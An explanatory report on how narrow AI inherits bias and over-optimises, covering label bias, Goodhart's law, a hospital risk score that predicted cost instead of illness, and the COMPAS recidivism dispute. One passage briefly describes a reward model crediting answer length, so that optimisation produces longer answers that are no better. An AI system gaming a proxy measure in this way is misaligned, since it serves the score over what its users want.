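# How narrow AI systems inherit bias and over-optimise

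## What narrow AI is and the two ways it fails

Narrow AI is artificial intelligence built or used for a single task, such as scoring loan applicants, reading X-rays or choosing which posts to show in a social media feed. Developers usually build such a system with machine learning, adjusting a program on a large set of past cases until it scores well on one numerical measure of success. One recurring failure is that the system can reproduce, and sometimes enlarge, unfair patterns in the records it learns from. The other is that it can over-optimise, pushing one measure or one way of working beyond the point where this serves its intended purpose.

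Narrow AI is usually defined by contrast with general-purpose AI. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a research review that governments agreed to support at the 2023 AI Safety Summit, describes narrow AI as specialised for one specific task or a few very similar ones. According to the report, such systems are used in medicine, advertising and banking, and can cause damage such as biased hiring decisions, car crashes and harmful treatment recommendations. General-purpose systems can perform a variety of tasks, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the next edition.

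The line between narrow and general AI is blurry. If a bank uses a general language model only to sort complaint letters, the 2025 edition still counts the model as general-purpose because of what else it could do. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026), by contrast, classes even large language models as mostly narrow, on the ground that people must re-prompt or retrain them whenever circumstances change in a way that matters. For bias and over-optimisation, the job a system does and the measure people judge it by matter most. This report therefore counts a general model as narrow AI wherever someone uses it for only one task.

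### How a system learns from records

Most systems that make decisions about people learn by supervised training. A lender, for example, starts with records of past borrowers. Each record contains inputs (income, existing debts, years in the current job) and a label, the outcome that the model will learn to predict. The label is 1 if the borrower repaid and 0 if the borrower defaulted. The model is a formula with adjustable numbers that turns a person's inputs into a prediction, such as a 0.9 probability of repayment.

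A loss function then measures each error, often as the squared difference between the prediction and the label. For a borrower who repaid, a prediction of 0.9 gives a loss of (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01, and a prediction of 0.2 gives 0.64. The training program averages this loss over all the records and changes the adjustable numbers a little at a time to reduce the average. The calculation includes nothing else, apart from optional terms that favour simpler formulas. Training doesn't account for fairness, or for whether the loan helped the borrower, unless the loss includes a term for it.

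*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes the step from prediction to decision as a rule: approve if the prediction exceeds a threshold, and refuse otherwise. People choose the threshold. A lender that raises it from 0.7 to 0.9 makes fewer bad loans but turns away more people who would have repaid. In a system that flags people for fraud, for example, the threshold sets the false positive rate, which is the share of innocent people the system flags. The same threshold can produce quite different false positive rates for two groups.

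### Where bias enters

Training treats the labels as correct, and so do the usual tests. As Maghool and Ceravolo (2026) point out in *The Gold in Bias*, these tests judge a model by how closely it reproduces labelled data. A model can therefore pass all of them and still be unfair.

People often blame "biased data", a term that covers several problems with different remedies. Suresh and Guttag (2019) illustrate this in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* with two imaginary engineers. One builds a smile detector that misses more smiles on women's faces than on men's, and she improves it by adding more pictures of women. Her colleague has a model that rates women as unsuitable for a job much more often than men, but adding more records of women changes nothing. More data helped the smile detector because it had been trained on too few pictures of women.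 The hiring model was trained on human ratings of candidates, so if the raters marked women down, more ratings from the same people would only reinforce the pattern.

Those ratings are a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people want to know. (Writers on fairness also use the word for an input, such as a postcode, that indirectly reveals group membership.) Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, use the term label bias for a systematic difference between the real outcome and the proxy used as its label. Their main example is arrest as a stand-in for crime. Two people who commit the same offences can have different arrest records if police patrol one person's neighbourhood more heavily. The model learns these systematic errors because, unlike random ones, they don't tend to cancel out over many records.

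Even accurate labels can lead to bias, because the world they describe may be unjust. Suresh and Guttag give the example of image search. In 2018, women ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies. A search engine that showed women in 5% of its pictures of chief executives would match the facts but also repeat a stereotype to everyone who searched. Whether this is bias depends on what the search engine is for. Maghool and Ceravolo claim more generally that bias has meaning only relative to a goal or reference standard, so no purely technical check can find it.

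Groups can also be missing or nearly missing from the records. About 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a widely used collection of 1.2 million labelled images, came from the United States, compared with 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Suresh and Guttag report that a classifier trained on it was worse at recognising some categories, such as "bridegroom", in pictures from Pakistan or India than in pictures from North America and Western Europe. The averaging in the loss function makes this worse. A group that supplies 5% of the records gets only 5% of the weight, so a formula that suits the other 95% can score well while fitting that group badly. This can happen even when 5% is the group's true share of the population.

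Records sometimes include people without showing their outcomes. A lender finds out whether someone repays only by lending to them, so its files hold outcomes only for applicants whom earlier loan officers approved. If those officers held one group to a stricter standard, the few members of it who got loans are probably unusually safe borrowers. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It spoils testing as well as training, as D'Amour (2025) recounts in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, drawing on work for a company that made very small loans. When an officer had approved a loan that the model would have refused, the repayment record showed which was right, but when the officer had refused a loan that the model would have approved, there was no repayment record to check. Without further assumptions, testers can only put upper and lower bounds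 on how the model compares with the officers, and the bounds widen with the share of applicants whom the officers refused and the model would accept.

*Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives bail and hiring as further examples of this gap. A court learns whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if it grants release, and an employer sees job performance only for the people it hires. Closing the gap requires exploration, which means accepting some uncertain candidates to learn how they turn out.

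The newest source of bias is another model, because developers now train many systems partly on text that a language model wrote. Bengio and colleagues describe one example, distillation, in which a "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher". In *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) had a language model write biased material, including biographies of professionals such as nurses and architects. They mixed this material with real data in shares from 5% to 50% and trained the same model further on the mixture. At every share, the model became better at matching men's biographies to their professions and worse at matching women's. The salaries it recommended rose for both sexes, but more for men.

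Li and colleagues call this bias inheritance. They deliberately prompted for most of the bias, so the experiment shows more about what biased text does in training data than about how much of it ordinary machine-written text contains. One result does bear on ordinary text. Biographies that the model wrote from a neutral prompt, with no gender cues or attempt at balance, led to the widest disparities when the model later recommended people for hiring. However, a modest share of biased data improved performance on tasks only loosely related to the bias, such as detecting hate speech.

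The name also fits the older routes, because in each a trained system reproduces unfair patterns already present in its data, labels or teachers. Bias amplification occurs when the disparity between groups is larger in a system's outputs than in its training data.

### Goodhart's law

The literature on over-optimisation began outside computing. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. The popular version is blunter: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

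*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens. In regressional Goodhart, picking the cases that score highest on an imperfect proxy also favours cases whose scores were raised by error. In extremal Goodhart, pushing the proxy to unusual values leads to conditions where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. In causal Goodhart, someone's intervention breaks the link between proxy and goal, as when a teacher raises marks without teaching anything. In adversarial Goodhart, other people or programs with their own aims exploit the metric, as in the possibly legendary story of colonial India, where the authorities paid for dead cobras and some residents bred cobras for the money.

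These differ a good deal in how much harm they do. Manheim and Garrabrant model the regressional kind as a measure equal to the goal plus random noise. Suppose the goal and noise both follow a bell curve around zero and vary equally. Then the best estimate of an applicant's true quality is half the score, so someone who scores 4 points above average is probably only about 2 points better. Higher scores still mean better applicants, so selection keeps helping, but by less than the scores suggest. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest variant to beat, because a statistician can discount the score. Manheim and Garrabrant call it unavoidable. Both are right, because the discount corrects the estimate but does not remove the noise.

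Extremal Goodhart is harder to predict, because the relationship between the measure and the goal may look good across the whole observed range and then change sharply outside it. Causal Goodhart can look like success for a long time. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from reward models, which developers train to score a chatbot's answers as a human judge would. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to give credit for length. Selecting for high scores then produces longer answers that are no better.

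### Past the point of diminishing returns

Critics often say that an AI system has gone "past the point of diminishing returns", usually meaning something worse than the economic term describes. In economics, returns diminish as soon as each extra unit of effort adds less than the one before, which can happen from the start and is no reason to stop. The critics may mean any of three things.

The score may keep rising after progress towards the goal has stopped, which wastes further effort. Or the score may rise while progress towards the goal is being lost. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the wasteful case the weak form of Goodhart's law and the harmful case the strong form. They prove that the outcome depends on how often the measure and the goal disagree by a very large amount. If such disagreements are rare enough, high scores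 still come mostly from cases that serve the goal. If they are fairly common (a "long tail" in statistics), the very highest scores can come mostly from the disagreements, and optimising the measure can undermine the goal.

The score rises both before and after the turning point, so nobody can locate that point from the score alone. Developers have plotted it for reward models, in experiments where they had a second, more trusted measure for comparison. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that developers cannot locate that point in advance without a mathematical description of the gap between objective and intention. Their much larger claim is about losing control of general-purpose AI, but their premise that a formal objective only approximates what its author wanted also holds for a loan model.

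The remaining meaning of over-optimisation is over-commitment, which involves no fault in the measure. A better use of the effort exists, but the system never tries it. It puts effort into one option after that option's marginal return (the gain from the next unit of effort) has fallen below that of the alternatives, or before anyone has tried them. Suppose two approaches to a problem yield 10√x and 8√x for x units of effort, their yields add up, and there are 100 units to divide between them.

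| Units on the first approach | Units on the second approach | Total yield |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 80 | 20 | about 125 |
| 61 | 39 | about 128 |
| 50 | 50 | about 127 |
| 0 | 100 | 80 |

The first approach returns more than the second at every equal level of effort. One unit of effort returns 10 from the first and 8 from the second. If the whole budget goes to one approach, the average return per unit is 1.0 for the first and 0.8 for the second. A system that compares early returns or such averages will therefore put the whole budget into the first approach, for a total return of 100.

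Marginal returns tell a different story. The first unit on the stronger approach yields 10, but the next adds only about 4.1, when it could have earned 8 on the weaker one. The hundredth adds about 0.5. The best split is the point where one more unit would add the same on either side, which means 5/√x = 4/√(100 − x). This gives x = 2,500/41, or about 61, and a total of about 128. (With these particular curves the marginal return is always half the average, so a system that kept comparing running averages at its current split would find the answer too. It would have to put some effort into the second approach first.)

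The exact split hardly matters, since dividing the effort evenly comes within 1% of the best result. The serious mistake is to put no effort into the second approach. The record of the first approach doesn't show this mistake, because its yield rises with every unit of effort and the measure is accurate throughout. Stopping early is sensible when the goal has begun to decline, but here it would only make the total smaller.

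### One omission, two failures

In *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, Manheim (2019) leaves bias from training data off a list of over-optimisation failures and treats it as a more basic design fault. The distinction has some merit, since a model can learn a prejudice from its labels long before anyone optimises hard. But inherited bias and over-optimisation can also be the same event, as Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show with their example of arrests.

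If two people have the same number of past arrests, the one whose neighbourhood is more heavily policed is more likely to be arrested again, so a model predicts arrests better when it includes neighbourhood. But under heavy policing, it takes fewer offences to build up the same arrest record. If the neighbourhood itself has little effect on whether people offend, the person who lives there has probably offended less than the other and will probably offend less in future, yet the model that includes neighbourhood gives that person the higher risk score. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that, in models of a common linear form, adding an input does this kind of damage whenever, among people whose other inputs are the same, it is related in opposite directions to the label (here, arrest) and the true outcome (offending). Analysts usually cannot check this condition because they have no record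 of the true outcome. If the label differs from the truth only by independent random noise, the problem disappears and more information generally helps.

In that example, the model's score improves while its predictions of the real outcome get worse, and the extra error falls on residents of heavily policed places. Both failures come from doing well on a measure that leaves something out, either offences the police never saw or an approach nobody tried. More training on the same measure does not add what is missing and can make the omission matter more.

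## A hospital risk score that predicted cost instead of illness

Hospital records mostly show the care that patients received, so a model trained on them can rate untreated patients as healthy. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found this error in a commercial score that American hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra care. Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. Outside researchers rarely see how a commercial product works, but this team had the score's inputs, the label it was trained to predict, its predictions and the patients' later health records, so they could trace the cause of the gap as well as measure it.

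### Who got extra care

Hospitals used the score to choose patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help coordinating treatment. These programmes are expensive, so hospitals want to give the places to the patients who would benefit most. Benefit is hard to estimate because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the programme. Hospitals therefore assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, and they buy software that forecasts need. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

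At the large academic hospital in the study, the software calculated each score from the previous year's insurance claims, which covered age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs. It did not use race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment, and asked primary care doctors to consider enrolling their patients between the 55th and 97th percentiles.

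The main sample consisted of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015, with about 100,000 patient-years of data in total. All of them had insurance, 71.2% through commercial plans and the rest through Medicare, the public programme mainly for people over 65. Differences in whether patients had insurance therefore cannot explain the study's findings.

### Equal scores, unequal health

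Obermeyer and colleagues compared Black and White patients who had the same score. If the score measured need equally well for both groups, the groups' average health in the following year should have matched. Statisticians call this calibration across groups. Measures of fairness can conflict, as they do in the dispute over recidivism scores, but calibration suits a score that hospitals treat as a ranking of need.

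At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the 3.8 among White patients. Because this count includes only diagnosed conditions, the researchers also looked at laboratory results and blood pressure readings. Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol, than White patients with the same score. Their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Judging by earlier studies, a gap that size is associated with a 30% difference in death rates.

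In the same comparison, by contrast, Black and White patients had similar costs. At the median score, care in the following year cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. The score was well calibrated for cost, and the developer had trained it to predict total medical spending. Healthcare Finance News identified the developer as Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group, and quoted its reply that the study had confirmed the model was "highly predictive of cost". The reply was correct, but the problem arose because the model predicted cost instead of illness.

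### Why an accurate forecast of cost misjudges need

Sicker people generally cost more, which makes cost a plausible proxy for need, but it understated the needs of Black patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, the health system spent an average of $1,801 a year less on those who were Black. Part of that gap reflects differences in which illnesses patients had, but $1,144 remained when Obermeyer and colleagues held the specific conditions constant.

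Two imaginary patients with invented costs show the effect. Ruth is White, Diane is Black, and each has four chronic conditions of equal severity. Suppose the health system spends $2,500 a year per condition on White patients and $2,000 on Black patients. A perfect model would predict that Ruth will cost $10,000 next year and Diane will cost $8,000. If the programme takes everyone with a forecast of at least $10,000, Ruth gets a place, but Diane would need a fifth condition to qualify.

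Let N be a patient's level of illness and s the amount spent per unit of illness, so the cost is C = sN. A perfect forecast gives the score R = C, so a patient with score R has illness N = R/s. When s is smaller, the same score means more illness. In the example, a score of $10,000 means four conditions for a White patient and five for a Black patient. This bias is present even though the forecast has no error, so predicting cost more accurately cannot remove it.

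Leaving out race doesn't help either, because the previous year's claims already reflect the lower spending. Diane's file lists fewer specialist visits and smaller bills than Ruth's, and the model correctly predicts that this will continue.

The shortfall appears only when Black patients are compared with White patients who are equally ill. On average, Black patients in the study cost more than White patients, at $8,442 a year against $7,540, and had slightly higher scores, but they were also much sicker, with 1.9 active conditions against 1.2.

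Equally ill Black and White patients received different amounts of care even though all of them had insurance. Obermeyer and colleagues could not separate the causes in their data, but they cite earlier research on possible causes. Poorer patients have more trouble with transport, time off work and childcare. Discrimination and distrust also play a part. When researchers randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White doctor, those who saw a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care. The pattern of spending fits these explanations, since Black patients had lower costs for planned services such as specialist visits and surgery, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

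The developer was following normal practice. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten of the most widely used scores, including this one, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

### How many patients the score passed over

To measure the problem, the researchers simulated a correction. They compared a White patient just above the cut-off with a Black patient just below it, and swapped the two if the White patient had fewer chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, the Black share of patients automatically identified for the programme rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

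This figure measures the gap in health at the cut-off. A corrected score would probably achieve less, because the swaps used each patient's actual number of conditions that year, which nobody knows when the hospital assigns places.

The doctors' review did little to catch the patients whom the score ranked too low. The programme enrolled 1.3% of the sample, and 19.2% of those enrolled were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant. The doctors could have raised the share to 26.9% without overruling the score's broad ranking, by choosing the patients with the worst predicted health from the same score bands.

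### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues attribute the problem to "label choice bias", the difference between the best possible prediction of what people want to know and the prediction of a model trained on the label they chose. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues describe the same problem as label bias, but the hospital data included other labels to try.

The researchers trained three new models on two-thirds of their data and tested them on the remaining third. All three used the same method, left out race, and differed only in the label they predicted: total cost, avoidable cost (spending on emergency visits and hospital stays), or the number of chronic conditions active that year. For each model, the table shows how much of the hospital's total cost and illness came from patients in the top 3% of scores.

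| Label | Share of total cost | Share of avoidable cost | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own label, but all three did reasonably well on the others. The racial make-up of the top group varied far more than accuracy did, and the Black share nearly doubled between the first row and the last. A developer who compared only predictive accuracy could have defended any of these labels.

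Avoidable cost is also a measure of money, but it produced a much smaller disparity than total cost. It is arguably closer to the programmes' purpose, because they mainly prevent the medical crises that put people in hospital, while increasing spending on primary care and help at home.

The developer then checked the findings on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The developer and the researchers retrained the score on an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, keeping the same sample, inputs and training process. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions.

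That is a reduction of 41,014 out of 48,772, or 84%. Mullainathan, one of the researchers, worked at the Chicago Booth business school, which gives the reduction as 86% "according to one measure", but the counts in the paper support 84%. The 84% is the reduction in the extra illness that Black patients had at the same score. It doesn't directly measure how many more of them would get a place or how much healthier they would become. The researchers ran the test on stored data, before any hospital had used the new score.

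Even so, a large part of the bias went away without a special fairness technique. Reweighting the training records, which Amsterdam tried with a welfare-fraud model, would still have trained the score to predict cost.

### Equal rates as an alternative remedy

Another possible remedy is to require a score to select every group at the same rate, or to miss the same share of ill people in each. Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024) argue in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* that either rule can harm the people it is meant to protect. Their review of seven medical algorithms separates four complaints that are often confused: the use of race as an input, unequal decision rates, unequal error rates and label bias. They accept the finding about the hospital score, which they class as label bias, but argue that unequal rates are often not a sign of unfairness.

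The main example is screening for lung cancer. A scan can find a tumour early, but it can also lead to a false alarm, an invasive biopsy and complications. The recommended threshold for screening is a 2% risk of lung cancer, where the expected benefits roughly equal the expected harms. In data from the National Lung Screening Trial, a large American study, 62% of White people and 74% of Black people were above that threshold. The table shows how the threshold would have to change to equalise either the screening rates or the share of cancers missed.

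| Group | Above the 2% threshold | Threshold for equal screening rates (62%) | Cancers missed at the 2% threshold | Threshold for equal miss rates (about 15%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 62% | 2.0% | 13% | 2.1% |
| Black | 74% | 2.6% | 10% | 2.3% |
| Hispanic | 36% | 1.2% | 44% | 1.1% |
| Asian | 35% | 1.2% | 28% | 1.3% |

Equalising screening rates would deny a Black person with a 2.3% risk a scan likely to do more good than harm, and would send a Hispanic person with a 1.5% risk for one likely to do more harm than good. Equalising miss rates would move the threshold away from 2% for all four groups, leaving some members of every group worse off. Neither rule accounts for differences between the groups in the proportion of members at high risk.

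The argument depends on accurate risk estimates. In the hospital case, a shared cut-off treated equally ill people differently because the same score meant different levels of illness. Checking for unequal selection rates could have helped reveal the problem, although the remedy was to change the label. The argument also works best when everyone who would benefit can have the treatment. Care management places are scarce, so giving one to Diane may mean that Ruth goes without. Coots and colleagues discuss this kind of choice in allocating donor kidneys. They accept that policymakers may want some parity between groups, but think they should say so openly rather than pursue it through an inaccurate estimate of kidney function.

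They would judge an algorithm by how its decisions affect people, an approach philosophers call consequentialism. To illustrate this, they trained two models on about 18,000 people from a national health survey to decide who should have a blood test for diabetes. One model used race and the other did not. The model without race was badly calibrated, overestimating risk for White people and underestimating it for Asian people. Yet 94% of people got the same recommendation from both models, and most of the others were close to the threshold, where a test makes little difference. Using race improved the overall benefit of screening by only 0.2%.

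That calculation assumes a fixed cost for each test and a fixed benefit for each case found. It leaves out possible harms of using race at all, such as stigma or support for the idea that race is a biological category. Coots and colleagues acknowledge both limits. Anyone who applies their method has to put values on these costs, benefits and harms, and people will disagree about them. Still, the diabetes example shows that a large statistical disparity can have small practical effects, which could not have been seen from accuracy figures alone.

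### Cost-based scores still in use

Years after the study, health programmes still use spending as a label. *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* (Sheth, Anders and colleagues, 2026) reports that care management programmes in Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for people on low incomes, typically use scores that predict future cost or hospital use. The formula for paying private insurers in Medicare Advantage also relies on past spending patterns. A study of more than 4.3 million Medicare beneficiaries, reported by Managed Healthcare Executive (2025), found that this formula can set payments for Black and Hispanic people below what their care requires. The mechanism is the same as in the hospital score, but it affects an insurer's budget before it affects any patient.

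Changing the label also looks possible in Medicare payment. Stanford HAI's *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms* describes two algorithms that aim for fairer spending targets, set using a measure of spending disparity. Overall predictive performance did not decline.

Hospitals that buy a finished product may not know what label it uses. *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care* (Runquist, 2026) urges hospital leaders to demand such transparency from vendors and to audit a tool before buying it. US federal requirements on this are narrowing, which leaves more of the checking to buyers.

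Other researchers have questioned the assumption that the neediest patients benefit most. A patient in a coma will have very high costs but can gain little from a care coordinator, while someone who has just started taking insulin may gain a lot. Sheth and colleagues compared two groups of clinics in Washington State, with 9,266 patients in total. One group kept ranking patients by their risk of emergency visits and hospital stays, while the other switched to ranking them by how much the programme would probably reduce that risk. After the switch, the second group's patients made 92.4 fewer such visits per 1,000 months of membership than expected from the comparison group, with similar effects across racial groups.

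This is encouraging, but the clinics were not assigned at random, and some of the researchers work for Waymark, the company that runs the programme and earns money from the savings. Both groups included only patients whom the risk score had placed in the top 30%, so both methods left out anyone it had wrongly ranked lower.

Predictions of benefit can also reflect inequality. Some lung-screening models predict how many years of life a scan would add. Black Americans have a shorter average life expectancy, partly for social reasons such as income, so Coots and colleagues warn that these models may reflect social disadvantage as well as the medical benefit of the scan.

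Later evidence mostly supports using the number of chronic conditions, the label that did best in 2019. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tests labels by measuring how readily a model can learn from each group's records. Among high-risk patients, this measure differed clearly between Black and White people when the label was cost, but the difference disappeared when the label was chronic conditions. Some difference remained among lower-risk patients.

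But a diagnosis appears in the records only after someone sees a doctor, so recorded diagnoses also depend on access to care. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (2026) compares models trained on recorded diagnoses with models trained on measured blood values. Each model flagged 10% of participants for testing. Among non-white participants with undiagnosed diabetes, the model trained on diagnoses flagged 32%, and the one trained on blood values flagged 89%. Results for white participants were the same with both models.

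Most of that gain came from testing more people. The model trained on blood values selected 74% of the non-white participants without a recorded diagnosis, up from 26%. Under either model, only about 3% of those selected had diabetes, compared with 2.6% of the whole group, so both models were barely better than chance at identifying which non-white participants were ill. The new label corrected how much testing the group received, but finding the people in it who had diabetes would take better inputs.

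## Recidivism scores and disparities larger than those in the data

The hospital score reproduced a disparity already in its label, but a system can also turn a modest difference between groups in its data into a much larger difference in its decisions. Much of the research on this uses records from COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of recidivism, or committing another crime. The same records led to a long argument about what makes such a score fair.

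### The dispute over COMPAS

The company Northpointe developed the COMPAS software. In Broward County, Florida, most people who enter jail after an arrest answer its questionnaire and receive a score from 1 to 10. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The county uses the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained two years of these scores and matched them with later criminal records. It treated a medium or high score as a prediction of recidivism and counted defendants as recidivists if they had a new arrest within two years. The percentages below follow from the counts in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*.

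| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Had a new arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged (medium or high score) | 59% | 35% |
| Flagged, among those with no new arrest | 45% | 23% |
| Not flagged, among those with a new arrest | 28% | 48% |
| Had a new arrest, among those flagged | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Among defendants who were not arrested again, it had flagged Black defendants almost twice as often as White ones. Among those who were, it had failed to flag White defendants far more often than Black ones. Northpointe replied that flags were about equally accurate for both groups, since 63% of flagged Black defendants and 59% of flagged White defendants were arrested again. Other researchers found that individual scores were also calibrated across the two groups. Chouldechova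 (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, checked the same data and confirmed both sides' findings.

ProPublica's data contained a mistake, but it doesn't settle the dispute. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), Matias Barenstein showed that ProPublica had dropped people with less than two years of follow-up only if they had no new arrest. This raised the overall recidivism rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. It hardly changed the false positive rate, which is calculated only from people without a new arrest, or the false negative rate, which is calculated only from people with one. The racial gap also remained when ProPublica counted only high scores as flags, with false positive rates of 16% for Black defendants and 5% for White defendants. After Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds of a wrong flag were still 1.7 times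 as high for Black defendants.

### Why both sides could be right

An equation that holds for any yes-or-no prediction explains how both sets of findings can be true. It has four terms, each calculated separately for each group:

- p is the base rate, the share of the group who have the outcome (here, a new arrest).
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who have the outcome.
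- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of people with the outcome whom the score does not flag.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people without the outcome whom the score flags.

In a group of N people, pN have a new arrest, and the score correctly flags pN(1 − FNR) of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying these gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing by (1 − p)N, the number of people without a new arrest, gives the false positive rate:

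FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a score has the same PPV and FNR in two groups of 1,200 people each. In both groups, 60% of the people it flags have a new arrest (a PPV of 0.6), and it misses 35% of the people who have one (an FNR of 0.35). In the first group the base rate is 0.5, so 600 people have a new arrest and the score flags 390 of them. Those 390 are 60% of all flags, so the score also flags 260 of the 600 people without a new arrest, or 43%. In the second group the base rate is 0.4. The score flags 312 of the 480 people with a new arrest and 208 of the 720 people without one, or 29%. Although the PPV and FNR are equal, the score is one and a half times as likely to flag people without a new arrest in the first group as in the second.

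When base rates differ, a score with equal PPVs must therefore have unequal false positive rates, unequal false negative rates, or both, unless it never flags anyone wrongly. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for calibrated scores at about the same time. No adjustment to COMPAS could have fully satisfied both ProPublica and Northpointe.

The equation allows for smaller gaps than those in Broward County, because one kind of error can be reduced by accepting more of the other, though the increase can be large. Chouldechova calculated that, with the PPV held at the White defendants' level, lowering the Black defendants' false positive rate to match the White defendants' would raise their false negative rate to around 70%, so the score would miss most of the Black defendants who reoffend.

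Unequal error rates matter most when a flag leads to a harsher penalty. Suppose courts added a year to the sentence of every flagged defendant. Among defendants who would not be arrested again, the average added time would differ between the groups by 12 months multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. With ProPublica's figures, Black defendants would serve about 2.6 months longer on average than White defendants as a result. If a flag led to help instead, such as a place on a treatment programme, the same gap would favour Black defendants.

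### How a cut-off enlarges a disparity

In the Broward figures, the rate of new arrests was 12 percentage points higher among Black defendants than among White defendants, but the rate of flags was 24 points higher. The impossibility result concerns errors and does not explain why the gap in flags is larger. Turning a probability into a yes-or-no decision can widen a gap in this way.

Suppose two groups are the same size, and 60% of the first and 40% of the second have some outcome. If group membership is the only useful input, a good model correctly gives everyone in the first group a probability of 0.6 and everyone in the second a probability of 0.4. But anyone who must answer yes or no, and wants to be right as often as possible, will say yes for the whole first group and no for the whole second group. These answers are right 60% of the time, which is the best possible result, but they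 turn a 20-point difference between the groups into a 100-point difference.

*Mind the Gap* (Plecko and Bareinboim, 2024) gives a more extreme example. A company that used to hire 51% of its male applicants and 49% of its female applicants starts hiring anyone whose predicted chance of being hired is at least 50%. The prediction is based only on sex, so the company hires every man and no women. Of the resulting 100-point disparity, 2 points come from the data and 98 from the cut-off. A cut-off can also reduce a disparity, which Plecko and Bareinboim call bias amelioration. If the predicted chances were 10% and 40%, the same rule would reject everyone, leaving no disparity.

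How much a model amplifies a disparity depends on how informative its inputs are. *Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction* (2024) points out that with no useful inputs, even the best possible classifier assigns every case to the most common class. With perfect information, it classifies every case correctly and amplifies nothing. Between these extremes, the average error of the model's probabilities sets an upper limit on the amplification. COMPAS has far from perfect information. ProPublica found that its risk categories correctly ranked pairs of defendants, one who reoffended and one who did not, about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

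### Measuring amplification

The simplest measure of amplification subtracts the disparity in the data from the disparity in the model's outputs. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) use it in *BRIDGE the Gap* to study software that marks short written answers in science tests, comparing pupils who are still learning English with other pupils. A positive result means that the gap in top marks is wider under the software than under human markers.

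They also show which errors produce it. Let FP be the share of a whole group to which the model wrongly assigns the outcome, and FN the share for which it wrongly fails to predict it. (These are shares of everyone in the group, unlike the FPR and FNR above.) The model's rate for a group exceeds the true rate by FP − FN, so for groups A and B:

amplification = (FP for A − FP for B) + (FN for B − FN for A)

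In Broward County, the share of defendants COMPAS flagged was 24 points higher for Black defendants than for White defendants, while the share arrested again was 12 points higher. The gap in the scores was therefore twice the gap in the outcomes they were supposed to predict. Two kinds of error account for the extra 12 points. COMPAS wrongly flagged 21.8% of all Black defendants and 14.2% of all White defendants, a difference of 7.6 points. It also failed to flag some defendants who were arrested again, who made up 18.8% of all White defendants and 14.4% of all Black defendants, a difference of 4.4 points. This comparison doesn't strictly show amplification, which is measured against a model's own training data, because Northpointe drew on arrest data from across the United States.

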